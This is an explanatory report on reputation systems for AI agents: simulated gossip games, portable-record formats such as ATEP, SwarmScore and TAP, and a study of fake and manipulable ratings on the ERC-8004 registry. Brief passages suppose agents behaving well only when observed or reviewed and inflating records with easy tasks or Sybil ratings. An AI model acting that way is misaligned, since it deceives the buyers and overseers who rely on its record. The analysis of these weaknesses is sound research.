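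The researchers tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma (the kind of game Friedman and Resnick used), a voluntary resource-sharing game, and an investment game in which one agent entrusts money to another. Cooperation lasted in all three games with RepuNet but broke down without it. Removing any single component of RepuNet reduced cooperation, sometimes to the point of collapse. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off agents that cheated.

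This is good evidence that reputations can help such groups cooperate, but the result could have several explanations. Agents may have behaved better to protect their reputations, or decent agents may have found one another and stopped dealing with the rest. Such sorting would help the importer choose a payments agent, but it wouldn't make any agent more honest. The system also repeatedly prompts agents to consider how others see them, which might itself encourage good behaviour.

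RepuNet's agents preferred to share positive gossip, whereas Ren and colleagues say that humans prefer negative gossip. If agents in real markets also preferred positive gossip, warnings about a dishonest agent would spread slowly. Humans can also be reluctant to criticize when their names are attached. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return.

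*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests a harder case, in which every agent is purely self-interested. The agents play a repeated donation game in which the recipient can never repay the donor, and they post public gossip about one another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if each agent reads the others' messages before deciding how to act.

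*SODE* (2026) describes two tests that could separate the two explanations of RepuNet's success. The first measures how an agent's rate of cooperation changes when it meets a stranger with a high, medium or low public score. The second varies whether others can observe the agent and looks for changes in its own conduct. Each encounter lasts a single round, so the agent cannot be hoping for a later favour from the same partner. Only the second test addresses whether an agent behaves better to protect its reputation, because an agent could pass the first by avoiding partners with low scores and still cheat whenever nobody was watching.

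### From simulated games to markets

Reputation also works more easily in these games than it would in a market. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the donor gets an accurate account of what the recipient did, and giving nothing is plainly selfish. In a market, when a payments agent pays a supplier late, the delay may be the bank's fault, and a customer's complaint may be false. The game also has only twelve players, who can't flood it with fake identities or return under a new name after a bad round.

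The incentives are artificial as well. Vallinder and Hughes tell each agent to maximise its units and that the best-performing half will survive. A deployed payments agent is normally told to pay invoices, and might ignore its public rating unless its operator told it to care. An operator could also tell it to behave well only on jobs that customers are likely to review. Simulated games without operators cannot show how often that would happen, or whether the prospect of losing business would prevent it.

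## How could a reputation be carried from one platform to another?

Suppose a payments agent has completed 1,000 jobs on platform A, 980 of them successfully, and applies for work on platform B, where it has no record. Stone (2026), who proposes a format for agents' records called *ATEP*, describes almost the same case and complains that the agent "starts from zero" on the new platform. Platform B would waste good evidence if it ignored the agent's record, but believing all of it would be risky.

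### What platform B has to check

Platform B needs to know that the applicant is the agent that did the jobs on platform A. A may know the agent by an account number and B by a web address. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that business platforms increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats. A cryptographic key can connect the two identifiers. If A's record includes the agent's public key, B can send the agent a random number and ask it to sign the number with the matching private key. A valid signature shows that the applicant controls that private key, but not that it still runs on the same model.

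B also needs to know that A issued the record, which A can show by signing it.

A genuine record can still mislead B by omission. Suppose the agent also did 200 jobs on platform C and succeeded in only 120. Its overall success rate is 91.7%, but its operator has an incentive to show B only the 98% from A. An operator can also choose which agent to show. If it runs twenty identical agents that each succeed 90% of the time, then after 50 jobs each there is about a 90% chance that the best has at least 48 successes, or 96%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a forecasting contest for AI agents with results recorded on a blockchain, claims that such a record "cannot be selectively reported". That may be true of forecasts made under one name, but an operator can still run many agents and advertise only the luckiest.

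B also needs to know what A's numbers mean. A might count a payment as successful when the agent's software finishes without an error, and B only when the supplier confirms that the money arrived. Chishti and colleagues propose separate records for each kind of work, which would help if A and B divided up the work in the same way. A credential can also name the test behind a score. A sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on a named version of a public benchmark, with separate scores for skills such as planning and a link to the full report. B could look up that benchmark, but it couldn't tell from "98% successful" alone what A had counted as a success.

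The record must be current, since an agent with 980 successes in March may have failed 30 times in April. A must also be honest. It might inflate its agents' records because it takes a fee on their jobs. An agent's operator might even own A, and could then invent 1,000 jobs and sign them with a valid key.

### Three ways to carry the record

Platform A could send platform B the agent's score when B asks for it. A could also give the agent a signed credential to keep and show to other platforms. Or A and its customers could write each result to a shared public ledger, such as a blockchain, for B to read.

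| What B must establish | Score sent by A | Signed credential held by the agent | Shared public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the same agent | Only if A and B can match their names for it | Yes, if the credential includes a key that the agent controls | Yes, if the agent controls the address in the record |
| A issued the record | Yes, over a secure connection | Yes, from the signature | Yes, if B knows A's address on the ledger |
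| Nothing is missing | For jobs on A, if A is honest | No, since the agent chooses what to show | For entries under one name, but not for other names or unrecorded jobs |
| A's measures mean something on B | No | No | No |
| The record is current | Yes | Only with an expiry date or a check with A | Yes, if A and its customers post results promptly |
| A is honest | No | No | No |
| What it reveals about clients | Usually only totals | Whatever the credential contains | Possibly each client's address and the date, permanently |

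A's honesty and the meaning of its measures don't depend on how the record travels, so no choice of design can settle them.

The ledger is the worst option for privacy. If the importer rates the agent from a wallet that competitors recognise, they can see when the importer hired a payments agent, and the importer can never delete the entry. A score sent by A reveals little about clients, but A learns that the agent is looking for work elsewhere.

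Of these methods, credentials can reveal the least about an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how an agent can disclose only the details a platform needs by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. These proofs can also prevent platforms from linking the agent's activity on one platform to its activity on another. But that makes it harder to catch an agent that leaves out bad records, because platform B can't tell that the agent with a good record on platform A is the same one that failed on platform C.

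*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "negative credentials", signed statements of an agent's misconduct. An agent is unlikely to show these to a new platform, so the issuer would have to publish them where the platform can find them without the agent's help. A sensible system might therefore let agents carry their own good records but record serious failures in a public list.

Tomašev and colleagues compare a slightly different set of models. In their version of the ledger, each completed task leaves a permanent entry recording its outcome, the resources used, and whether the agent met its deadline and other constraints. They point out that an agent could inflate this record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. To address this, they suggest a "web of trust", in which an agent collects signed credentials for particular skills from other parties instead of a single score. A buyer could then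 ask for a legal translation credential from a reputable consortium, for example. This makes it harder to pass off easy work as evidence of a difficult skill, but the agent can still leave out its bad reviews.

The other model in their comparison, behavioural metrics, scores how an agent works, for instance how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. Any of the three routes could carry these scores, but computing them requires access to the agent's logs, which outsiders rarely have. Tomašev and colleagues compared the models conceptually, without testing them against each other.

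### ATEP

Ben Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI wrote both ATEP (Agent Trust and Execution Passport) and a scoring proposal called SwarmScore. Both are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They are individual submissions, although Stone calls each an open standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. A draft's appearance on the IETF's website does not mean the IETF has adopted it, and both drafts carry a notice to cite them only as "work in progress".

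| | ATEP | SwarmScore V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted | All sessions on the issuing platform | Browser sessions and escrow transactions in the last 90 days |
| What counts as success | The session ended as "completed" | The platform verified the session, or the payment settled |
| Main result | Lifetime success rate, a trust tier and badges | Score from 0 to 1,000 and a tier |
| Kind of work | Websites visited, types of action, optional specialities | Only the two categories above |
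| Model, tools or instructions | No field | No field |
| Money | Total and average cost, in the private version | No transaction values |
| Agent's own key | Optional | No field |
| Who signs | The platform, with a public-key signature | The platform, with a shared secret |
| Age limit | Recommended check that the record is under 24 hours old | Expiry date, a week after issue in the sample |

An ATEP passport would show B the agent's 1,000 sessions and 98% success rate. It has no field for the client's opinion, how the platform checked the work, or the agent's configuration. The success rate covers the agent's whole life, so the payments agent described earlier, whose rate fell from 98% to 70%, would still qualify for ATEP's "95% Success Rate" badge with a lifetime rate of 95.2%. The badge expires after 90 days, but the platform renews it using the same lifetime rate.

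The tiers are a worse problem, because they depend on how many sessions an agent has had, not on how well those sessions went. An agent reaches the BASIC tier after 10 sessions, VERIFIED after 50 if it also has a key, and TRUSTED after 200 if someone at the platform approves it. An agent with a key would therefore become VERIFIED even if it failed all of its first 50 sessions. Under Stone's default settings, it could then fill in login forms, and a marketplace might hold only 80% of its payment in escrow. It would never lose the tier automatically, however badly it performed afterwards. Only TRUSTED agents may make payments, so the manual approval offers some protection where it matters most to the importer.

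The March 2026 version of Stone's draft used HMAC, in which the same secret key both makes and checks a signature. B would need A's secret key to check a passport and could then forge passports in A's name. The September version fixes this by using Ed25519, a public-key method. A signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

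In Stone's draft, the receiving platform checks the passport's signature and date, then accepts the statistics but decides on its own tier for the agent. The steps don't require the agent to prove that it controls the key in its passport, although the draft's changelog mentions co-signing by agents, which could serve this purpose. Stone recommends that the receiving platform treat the statistics as advisory and suggests that it might require about five local jobs before honouring an imported tier.

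B can't rely on the public version of the passport alone, because it omits A's signature and the agent's key. The full version includes both, but it also shows the agent's costs and every website it has worked on. Even the public version lists the 50 websites where the agent has worked most. If the agent works inside its customers' own systems, this list reveals some of its customers.

ATEP also describes how an aggregator could combine passports from several platforms, adding up the sessions and averaging the success rates. Nothing in the format shows that the set is complete, so the operator of the payments agent could supply the passport from A and leave out the one from C.

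### SwarmScore

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes to reduce a record to one number. The two inputs are browser tasks verified through Conduit, a system from SwarmSync, and transactions under AP2, a protocol for payments by agents. If an agent succeeded in a share *p* of its *n* browser tasks and a share *q* of its *m* transactions over the last 90 days, then, apart from rounding down,

score = 400 × *p* × min(1, *n*/100) + 600 × *q* × min(1, *m*/50)

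The min terms are supposed to stop an agent with a short, lucky record from scoring too well. But below 100 browser tasks, *p* × *n*/100 is just the number of successes divided by 100, so failures make no difference. Failures also make no difference below 50 transactions.

| Agent | Browser tasks | Transactions | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 76 of 76 succeed | 38 of 38 succeed | 760 | STANDARD |
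| Often fails | 76 of 99 succeed | 38 of 49 succeed | 760 | STANDARD |

B could distinguish these agents by the success rates on the certificate, but not by the score. The formula also suits some businesses much better than others. A payments agent that never uses Conduit can score at most 600 even if every transaction succeeds, so it cannot reach the STANDARD tier, which requires 700.

A good score gives the agent earlier access to money. For an agent with a score of 700, a marketplace would hold back only $440 of a $1,000 escrow payment and release the other $560 immediately. A better reputation therefore also increases how much an operator could take by cheating, as in the *Tempting the Agent* model.

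SwarmScore V1 relies on HMAC, so third parties can't verify a certificate without trusting the issuer, although Stone writes that they can. ATEP has since dropped HMAC as unsuitable for this kind of verification. Stone names ways to game the score, including choosing easy tasks and trading with buyer accounts that the operator controls. He refers readers to a later section for a full treatment, but that section covers only an administrative matter.

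The ATEP draft cites a reference implementation in SwarmSync's own code repository as evidence of use, and the sample SwarmScore certificate names SwarmSync as its issuer. Neither draft reports how many agents have real passports or scores, or names a second platform that accepts them. The code is evidence that someone has built the format, but not that a reputation has been carried from one platform to another.

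### Trustless Agents Plus

ERC-8004 uses a public ledger, but each blockchain has its own copy of the registry, and Xiong and colleagues found that scores earned on one chain do not carry over to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the writer's own agent, which has a different identifier and a separate reputation on each of three blockchains. Nothing in the registries proves that the three identifiers belong to the same agent.

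TAP gives such an agent one main identity on another blockchain, Push Chain. The owner links each existing identity by signing a message with the key that controls it, and no two agents can claim the same one. Approved reporters then submit summaries of the agent's ratings from each linked chain. The main identity can't be transferred, so an owner can't openly sell a good record, though they could presumably still give a buyer the private key.

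TAP combines the ratings into a score out of 10,000. An average rating of 100 gives 7,000 points, and lower averages give proportionately fewer. TAP reduces these points by up to half if the agent has fewer than 1,024 ratings. It adds 500 points for each chain on which the agent has ratings, up to 2,000, and subtracts any penalties for misconduct.

The bonus for using several chains can outweigh the quality of the work. An agent with at least 1,024 ratings scores 7,150 if it averages 95 on one chain, but 7,250 if it averages 75 across four. According to the post, the bonus makes it harder to farm a high score on one quiet chain. But an operator could collect most of the bonus by getting a single rating on each of three extra chains.

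TAP handles identity well, since the signed links show that one owner controls all the names. It only partly prevents owners from omitting bad records. Penalties stay with the main identity even if the owner removes the link to the chain where the offence happened, but ordinary bad ratings don't, so an owner can leave out a chain where customers were unhappy. The combined score is also only as reliable as the ratings that go into it. Xiong and colleagues write that a verifiable link between identities and trustworthy ratings on each chain must both be in place before reputations are shared, and TAP supplies only the link.

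Buyers can check how old a score is and see the figures for each chain separately. Other programs can read the score directly only on Push Chain, though access from other chains is planned. The post gives addresses for working contracts but not the number of agents that have linked their identities.

### Why platforms may refuse to take part

The best-documented reason platforms resist portable reputations is that portability makes it easier for sellers to leave. When Amazon imported eBay's ratings, eBay objected and made legal threats, according to *Takeaway Trust* (Hesse and Teubner, 2020). Smaller marketplaces have the opposite incentive, and two of them, Bonanza and TrueGether, invited sellers to bring their ratings from eBay and Amazon. Hesse and Teubner also cite a suggestion that large platforms might silently agree not to import each other's ratings, since doing so would increase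 competition for all of them. This is a plausible prediction rather than an observed agreement.

European law probably doesn't force platforms to export ratings. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to move data they have provided to a platform, but a seller's ratings come from customers. Hesse and Teubner conclude that the article is unlikely to cover them. Only individuals have this right, so a company that runs a payments agent could not invoke it for the agent's record.

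Liability is a more speculative explanation. If A certifies an agent that then loses a customer's money on B, the customer might blame A. If A issues a bad record by mistake, the agent's operator might sue. The SwarmScore draft describes the score as "not a guarantee of performance" and advises platforms to obtain agents' consent, which suggests that Stone had such disputes in mind but isn't evidence that any platform has refused to export records because of them.

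Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, though no one has measured how often it stops a transfer. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may not want its client to know which other agents it hires, and that details of how the agent works may be trade secrets. A platform could export totals without these details, but the receiving platform would then have less to check.

Finally, demand may be too low to fund such a service. Hesse and Teubner list four failed start-ups that tried to combine people's reputations from different sites, and write that such services still struggle to find a profitable business model. But 94% of the Bonanza sellers in their data had imported ratings, so many sellers do want to when it is easy. The start-ups may have failed more because of buyers, or because platforms would not cooperate.

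### Imported ratings on human marketplaces

Experiments suggest that buyers give imported ratings some weight, but less than they give local ones. In *Unlocking Online Reputation*, Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek (2019) showed each of 403 participants from a student pool one profile on Airbnb, BlaBlaCar, eBay or Uber. The person in the profile had no ratings, a five-star average from 24 reviews on that platform, or the same average imported from one of the other three. Participants rated their trust in the person from 1 to 7.

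| Rating on the profile | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 3.77 |
| Five stars, imported | 4.21 |
| Five stars, from the same platform | 4.93 |

The imported rating was therefore worth 38% of a local one. Its value depended heavily on how similar participants thought the two platforms were. They considered a BlaBlaCar rating highly relevant to driving for Uber, and an eBay rating for an Uber driver the least relevant of all the combinations. Participants trusted an Uber driver with a perfect eBay rating less than a driver with no rating. This result comes from only about twenty people, but it suggests that an agent could lose trust by displaying every credential it owns.

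Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023), in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, showed 180 clients of five gig-work platforms worker profiles with imported ratings, local ratings, or both. They concluded that imported ratings may affect trust only when the type of job matches and the worker has no local ratings yet. Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024), in *The duality of reputation portability*, had 239 participants choose among four workers. Workers with more imported ratings attracted more demand, but imported ratings had a smaller effect than local ones. Tran Nhat and colleagues also warn that portability could concentrate work on a few "superstars" with very large imported records, to the disadvantage of other workers.

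Evidence from actual sales is less encouraging. Hesse and Teubner followed 4,506 sellers on Bonanza for four weeks. Sellers with ratings imported from eBay had higher average ratings than those without (4.97 stars against 4.52) but made fewer new sales (1.12 on average against 1.81). A gap of about 0.46 sales remained after the researchers controlled for each seller's rating, number of reviews and number of items. They found no clear effect on prices.

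This comparison does not show that importing ratings drove customers away, because the researchers did not decide at random who imported, and only 270 sellers had not. Hesse and Teubner suggest that large eBay sellers may use Bonanza to sell off old stock and pay it less attention. Buyers may also learn little from thousands of imported ratings when nearly every seller has them. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 187 online shoppers rated imported reputation as fairly important, at 5.6 out of 7 for online shops, though their answers may not match what they do when they buy.

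If software buyers behave like these people, the payments agent's record from A will help it most with its first few payments jobs on B and hardly at all after that. But none of these studies included software buyers, which might behave quite differently. The studies measured whether buyers valued an imported rating, not whether the rating predicted good work on the new platform. B could test that by giving small jobs to a few dozen agents with 98% records from A and counting how many of the jobs go well. The results would also give B some idea of whether A is honest and what it counts as a "success".

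## What happened when an open reputation registry went live?

ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for registering and rating AI agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, people had registered more than 170,000 agents and submitted about 155,000 ratings on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Because these records are public, researchers could count how many agents looked real and work out what it would cost to fake a good score.

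### How the registry works

The standard describes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of particular jobs, such as running a job again and comparing the results.

Suppose the importer hires agent number 4021 to pay its forty suppliers and is fairly satisfied. To leave a rating, the importer uses its wallet to send the Reputation Registry the agent's number, a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags. A value of 9250 with two decimal places means 92.50. The tags are words the importer chooses to describe what the value measures. The importer can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof that it paid the agent.

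The contract (the program that runs the registry on the blockchain) stores the rating unless it comes from the agent's owner or an operator the owner has approved. Only the importer can withdraw it later, according to Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry. The agent's owner can attach a reply, perhaps with evidence of a refund. Owners of 8.5% of the agents on Base have replied to a rating.

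The next buyer who considers agent 4021 can request a summary from the contract by supplying a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag. The contract returns the average of those reviewers' ratings. If the list contains the importer and two other customers who gave 80 and 60, the average is 77.5. If it contains only the importer, the average is 92.5. The contract stores no official score, so an agent's score depends on which reviewers the buyer lists. Another function returns the addresses of everyone who has rated the agent. A careless programmer could pass that whole list to the summary function, despite the standard's warning that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks.

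### Who may leave a rating

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let a client rate an agent only with the agent's permission, which the agent would give when it accepted a task. Only the permission went on the blockchain, and the client published the rating in a separate file. A later draft on Ethereum's standards website, apparently from October 2025, kept the permission requirement but moved the rating onto the blockchain, as a score from 0 to 100, so that other programs there could use it.

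This gave agents some control over their own reviews. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer wanted to let agents also withdraw permission they had already granted. Someone who appears to be one of the designers replied that they had deliberately left this out, because an agent would have a reason to withdraw permission whenever a client was unhappy. An agent could still refuse permission at the start, though a careful client could then refuse to hire it.

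The deployed version requires no permission to leave feedback. The designers do not seem to have published a reason for the change. The clearest argument for it comes from another participant in the thread, who wrote that requiring permission did not stop fake reviewers and "merely inhibits feedback instead of improving its quality". The October draft had already partly acknowledged this. An operator can inflate its agent's score by creating fifty fake clients and giving them all permission.

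But permission did offer some protection against strangers. A competitor trying to ruin agent 4021's score would first have needed the agent to accept a task. Now the competitor needs only a wallet and the network fee. The deployed version also lets reviewers enter almost any number, positive or negative, instead of a score from 0 to 100.

### Who registered

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

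| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, therefore had a valid registration file that declared a service. The researchers did not test whether these services did what they claimed, so some may not work. The count may also exclude some working agents, because a file counted as valid only if its type label exactly matched the official one. A quarter of the agents on Base had a file whose label did not match.

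Many of the other registrations came in bulk. More than a quarter of all registered agents, 49,187 in total, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to other addresses. Bulk registration isn't necessarily dishonest, since a platform might reserve identities for customers who will set up their agents later, but few owners do. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a registration file, and most owners who added one after registering did so within a day.

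In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, the forum user OB-David examined the registry on Ethereum up to 9 June and found that 95% of agents had no clients on record. That matches the share of unrated agents on Ethereum in Xiong and colleagues' data. About 61% of the agents in OB-David's main count came from bulk registrations.

OB-David also looked for agents that rate one another and found few. Most ratings came from ordinary blockchain accounts. Software can control these accounts too, so the ratings may not have come from humans. Replies to the post suggested that agents may also be judging each other in places the blockchain does not record. OB-David agreed that this could be a serious limitation on Ethereum, where fees are high, and pointed to the much greater activity on Base.

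More activity on Base has not meant more useful ratings. Of the 28,592 rated agents there, 11,800 had no link to a registration file. A buyer who found one of these could see its ratings but not what it did or how to hire it.

### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for treating an agent's average rating as a trust signal. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average as they like. Each rating must reflect a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent. Manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain from it.

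The ratings measure different things because the standard was designed to hold many kinds of measurement. Reviewers can record a score out of 100, the percentage of time an agent was online, its response time in milliseconds, or its revenue in dollars. Suppose an agent has a customer rating of 90, a 1 from a monitoring service that found it online, and a revenue report of $1,650. Averaging these values gives a meaningless score of about 580.

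A buyer can avoid that mistake by asking for ratings under one tag at a time. But the standard does not fix a scale for each tag, and reviewers score the same tag on different scales. On Ethereum, half of the ratings tagged "review" lie between 4 and 86, with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A reviewer who gives 4 out of 5 and another who gives 86 out of 100 roughly agree, yet their ratings average 45. Reviewers have also used "reachable" both as a yes-or-no answer and as a score.

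Common tags also differ between blockchains. On Ethereum they concern trust, quality and whether an agent is online. On BNB Smart Chain they include "personality" and "knowledge", and on Base many concern financial risk. An importer comparing payments agents across the three would find few ratings with the same label.

### One rating against 1,552

The most heavily rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one malicious reviewer could reduce that average to zero.

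If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and a new reviewer submits the value *v*, the new average is

(*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1)

To move the average to a target *t*, the reviewer submits

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The 1,552 existing ratings average 99.9, so they add up to about 155,000. A reviewer can bring the average to zero by submitting one rating of about −155,000. The same method can also raise an average. An agent with ten ratings that average 40 needs one more rating, of 645, to reach 95.

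More honest ratings do not help, because the attacker can enter a larger number. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so one rating could move an agent's score anywhere in the 0–100 range unless the agent had at least 10³⁶ ratings. The October 2025 draft would have prevented both the stranger's rating and the extreme number.

Restoring the limit of 100 would stop this attack but not manipulation in general. The number of top ratings needed to raise an average from *m* to *t* is

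*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, since (320 + 400)/8 = 90. Most agents need less help than that, because they have so few ratings. Among those with ratings that appeared to be out of 100, the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one more top rating, and between 68% and 88% could do so with five or fewer.

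With ratings limited to 0–100, 171 ratings of zero would be enough to pull the average of even the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90. They would cost about 46 cents on Base, plus the cost of funding the wallets. If the median replaced the mean, an attacker would need about as many ratings as there are honest ones, which would cost about $4 for this agent. A more robust formula therefore helps much less when ratings cost almost nothing, and Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out a complete defence from any formula that treats all reviewers alike.

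These attacks work only if the attacker's address is on the buyer's list of reviewers. An importer that requests ratings only from its own bank and freight company is safe from these attacks, but it will see a rating only if one of those companies has hired the agent and rated it.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

The registry lets reviewers rate agents they have not hired, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain cite neither a payment nor a task.

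Some of these reviewers might have hired the agent without attaching the proof. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Base by checking whether each reviewer had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments there use. Only 6.2% had, and the rest wrote 94.9% of the ratings.

That makes it very unlikely that most ratings came from paying x402 customers, but they aren't necessarily all fake. A customer could pay by card or use a different wallet, and some agents may work for free. A service that checks every hour whether an agent is online has no reason to pay the agent, and its results could be useful. The October draft mentioned such "watch tower" services. But the importer cannot tell an honest reviewer with no receipt from a dishonest one, so its position is much the same as if the ratings were fake.

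Ratings that cite a payment are currently no more trustworthy than those that don't, because the contract does not check the citation. A reviewer can cite a made-up payment or somebody else's.

### The price of a better score

Submitting a rating costs only the network's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent could reach an average of 90 with one top rating, so these fees are also the median costs of getting an agent to that threshold.

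Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of changing an agent's score with the money agents had received through x402. Among agents on Base with at least one payment traceable to them, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median agent had therefore received about 259 times that cost.

The comparison is loose. It leaves out payments through escrow or into shared wallets, so many agents may have received more. But an agent's past income is not the same as the profit from faking its score, and the study does not show that the customers who paid these agents ever looked at their ratings. It also does not cover whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score. The $0.70 figure suggests that most of these agents did very little traceable business, which would leave few honest customers to rate them.

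The incentive could be much larger for a payments agent. A thief could spend a few cents on a handful of top ratings and gain $5,000 if those ratings persuaded the importer to hand it over.

### Reviewers with the same funder

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were the same person by tracing the money used to set up their wallets. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and an operator who creates fifty wallets to praise its agent will often send all fifty their first money from one account. The researchers traced each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same wallet. They also used this method to link wallets across blockchains.

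The table shows how many reviewers they flagged and what happened when they deleted those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for agents with both kinds of rating | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

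Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. On Ethereum, most agents kept at least one rating, and scores typically fell for agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, so the flagged reviewers had been inflating those scores. The effect was largest for agents with a valid file and a declared service, whose median score fell by 15.9 points. The paper suggests that attackers target the agents that buyers are most likely to choose.

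Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners. Thousands of unrelated people may receive their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts, which often belong to services with many users, but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary accounts, and the paper does not describe excluding those accounts. A company that pays its customers' network fees would also look like one person with many wallets. The October draft encouraged apps to pay these fees to make leaving feedback easier.

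The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. An operator could fund its wallets from several exchanges or through a contract. On Base, the researchers found one operator who used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. A rule based only on funding from ordinary accounts would not connect these wallets.

Some flagged groups were almost certainly coordinated. Twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and posted 6,295 of them within a single day. An automated test or an attempt to collect rewards for activity might explain these ratings better than promotion does. Almost three-quarters of the scores were 70, which is an odd score to give an agent you want to promote, and deleting flagged ratings on that blockchain tended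 to raise scores. Nine wallets on Ethereum look more like ordinary boosters. They gave 90 ratings to just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were perfect scores.

Even if the funding method is often wrong, the ratings still lack evidence. Of the study's roughly 155,000 ratings, about 850 cited a payment or a task, and flagged reviewers wrote all but 57 of these. Nobody had verified the payments cited in those 57 either.

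### The same agents on two blockchains

If ratings measured something real about agents, those with good ratings on one blockchain should tend to have good ratings on another. Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents that, according to their files, were registered on at least two main blockchains, but far fewer had ratings on more than one.

For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation between their scores on the two blockchains was 0.05. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents ranked in the same order on both, and 0 would mean no relationship. For 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

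We can't conclude much from the second group because it is too small. In the first, nearly all the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain but anywhere from 40 to 100 on Base, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The agents' customers and jobs may also have differed. Still, the importer could learn almost nothing about an agent's score on one blockchain from its score on the other. Linking an agent's identities, as *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* does, would let the importer combine the two sets of ratings but wouldn't make either set more informative.

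### The designers' defence

The designers never presented the plain average as a finished reputation system. In the first draft, they wrote that scoring would "likely occur off-chain", in separate services that read the public ratings and apply their own methods. In the October draft, they predicted that some of these services would rate the reviewers. In the deployed version, buyers can choose whose ratings to count and which tag to use, and leave anything more complicated to outside services. Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after hearing back.

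This is a fair defence of the registry as a place to store data. A shared format makes it easier for competing services to score the same agents, and an error in one service's formula need not affect the others. Helixa, for example, already computes its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average.

But outside services still have to work with the ratings that exist. They can easily discard a rating of −155,000 and try to convert scores out of 5 into scores out of 100, but they cannot tell whether a reviewer hired an agent unless the blockchain or the reviewer provides evidence. According to Xiong and colleagues, the reviewer-reputation services that the designers expected do not yet exist.

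### Six proposed repairs

The study ends with six recommendations for the next version of the standard. The last column gives a likely difficulty with each.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Set one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it | Placeholder registrations | A live agent may still be useless |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for an overall rating | Ratings on different scales | Someone must maintain the list |
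| Replace the mean with a median or similar average, and limit each reviewer's influence | A single rating can control the score | Attackers can use many wallets |
| Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least report how many ratings have it | Ratings without a job | Operators can pay their own agents |
| Make influence cost more, through a forfeitable deposit or weights based on payments | Cheap manipulation | Honest reviewers may stop bothering |
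| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit each group's influence | Sybil attacks | Unrelated customers may share a funder |

Fixed scales would be the easiest of these to introduce. Xiong and colleagues point to one existing version of the registry that limits values to 0–100. CardZero, a company that makes wallets for agents, takes another approach. According to its developer's post in the *ERC-8004* thread, its registry on Base attaches a fingerprint of the reviewer's published scoring rules to every rating, so a buyer can ask only for ratings that follow rules it has read. The registry also records the value of each job and deliberately calculates no overall score.

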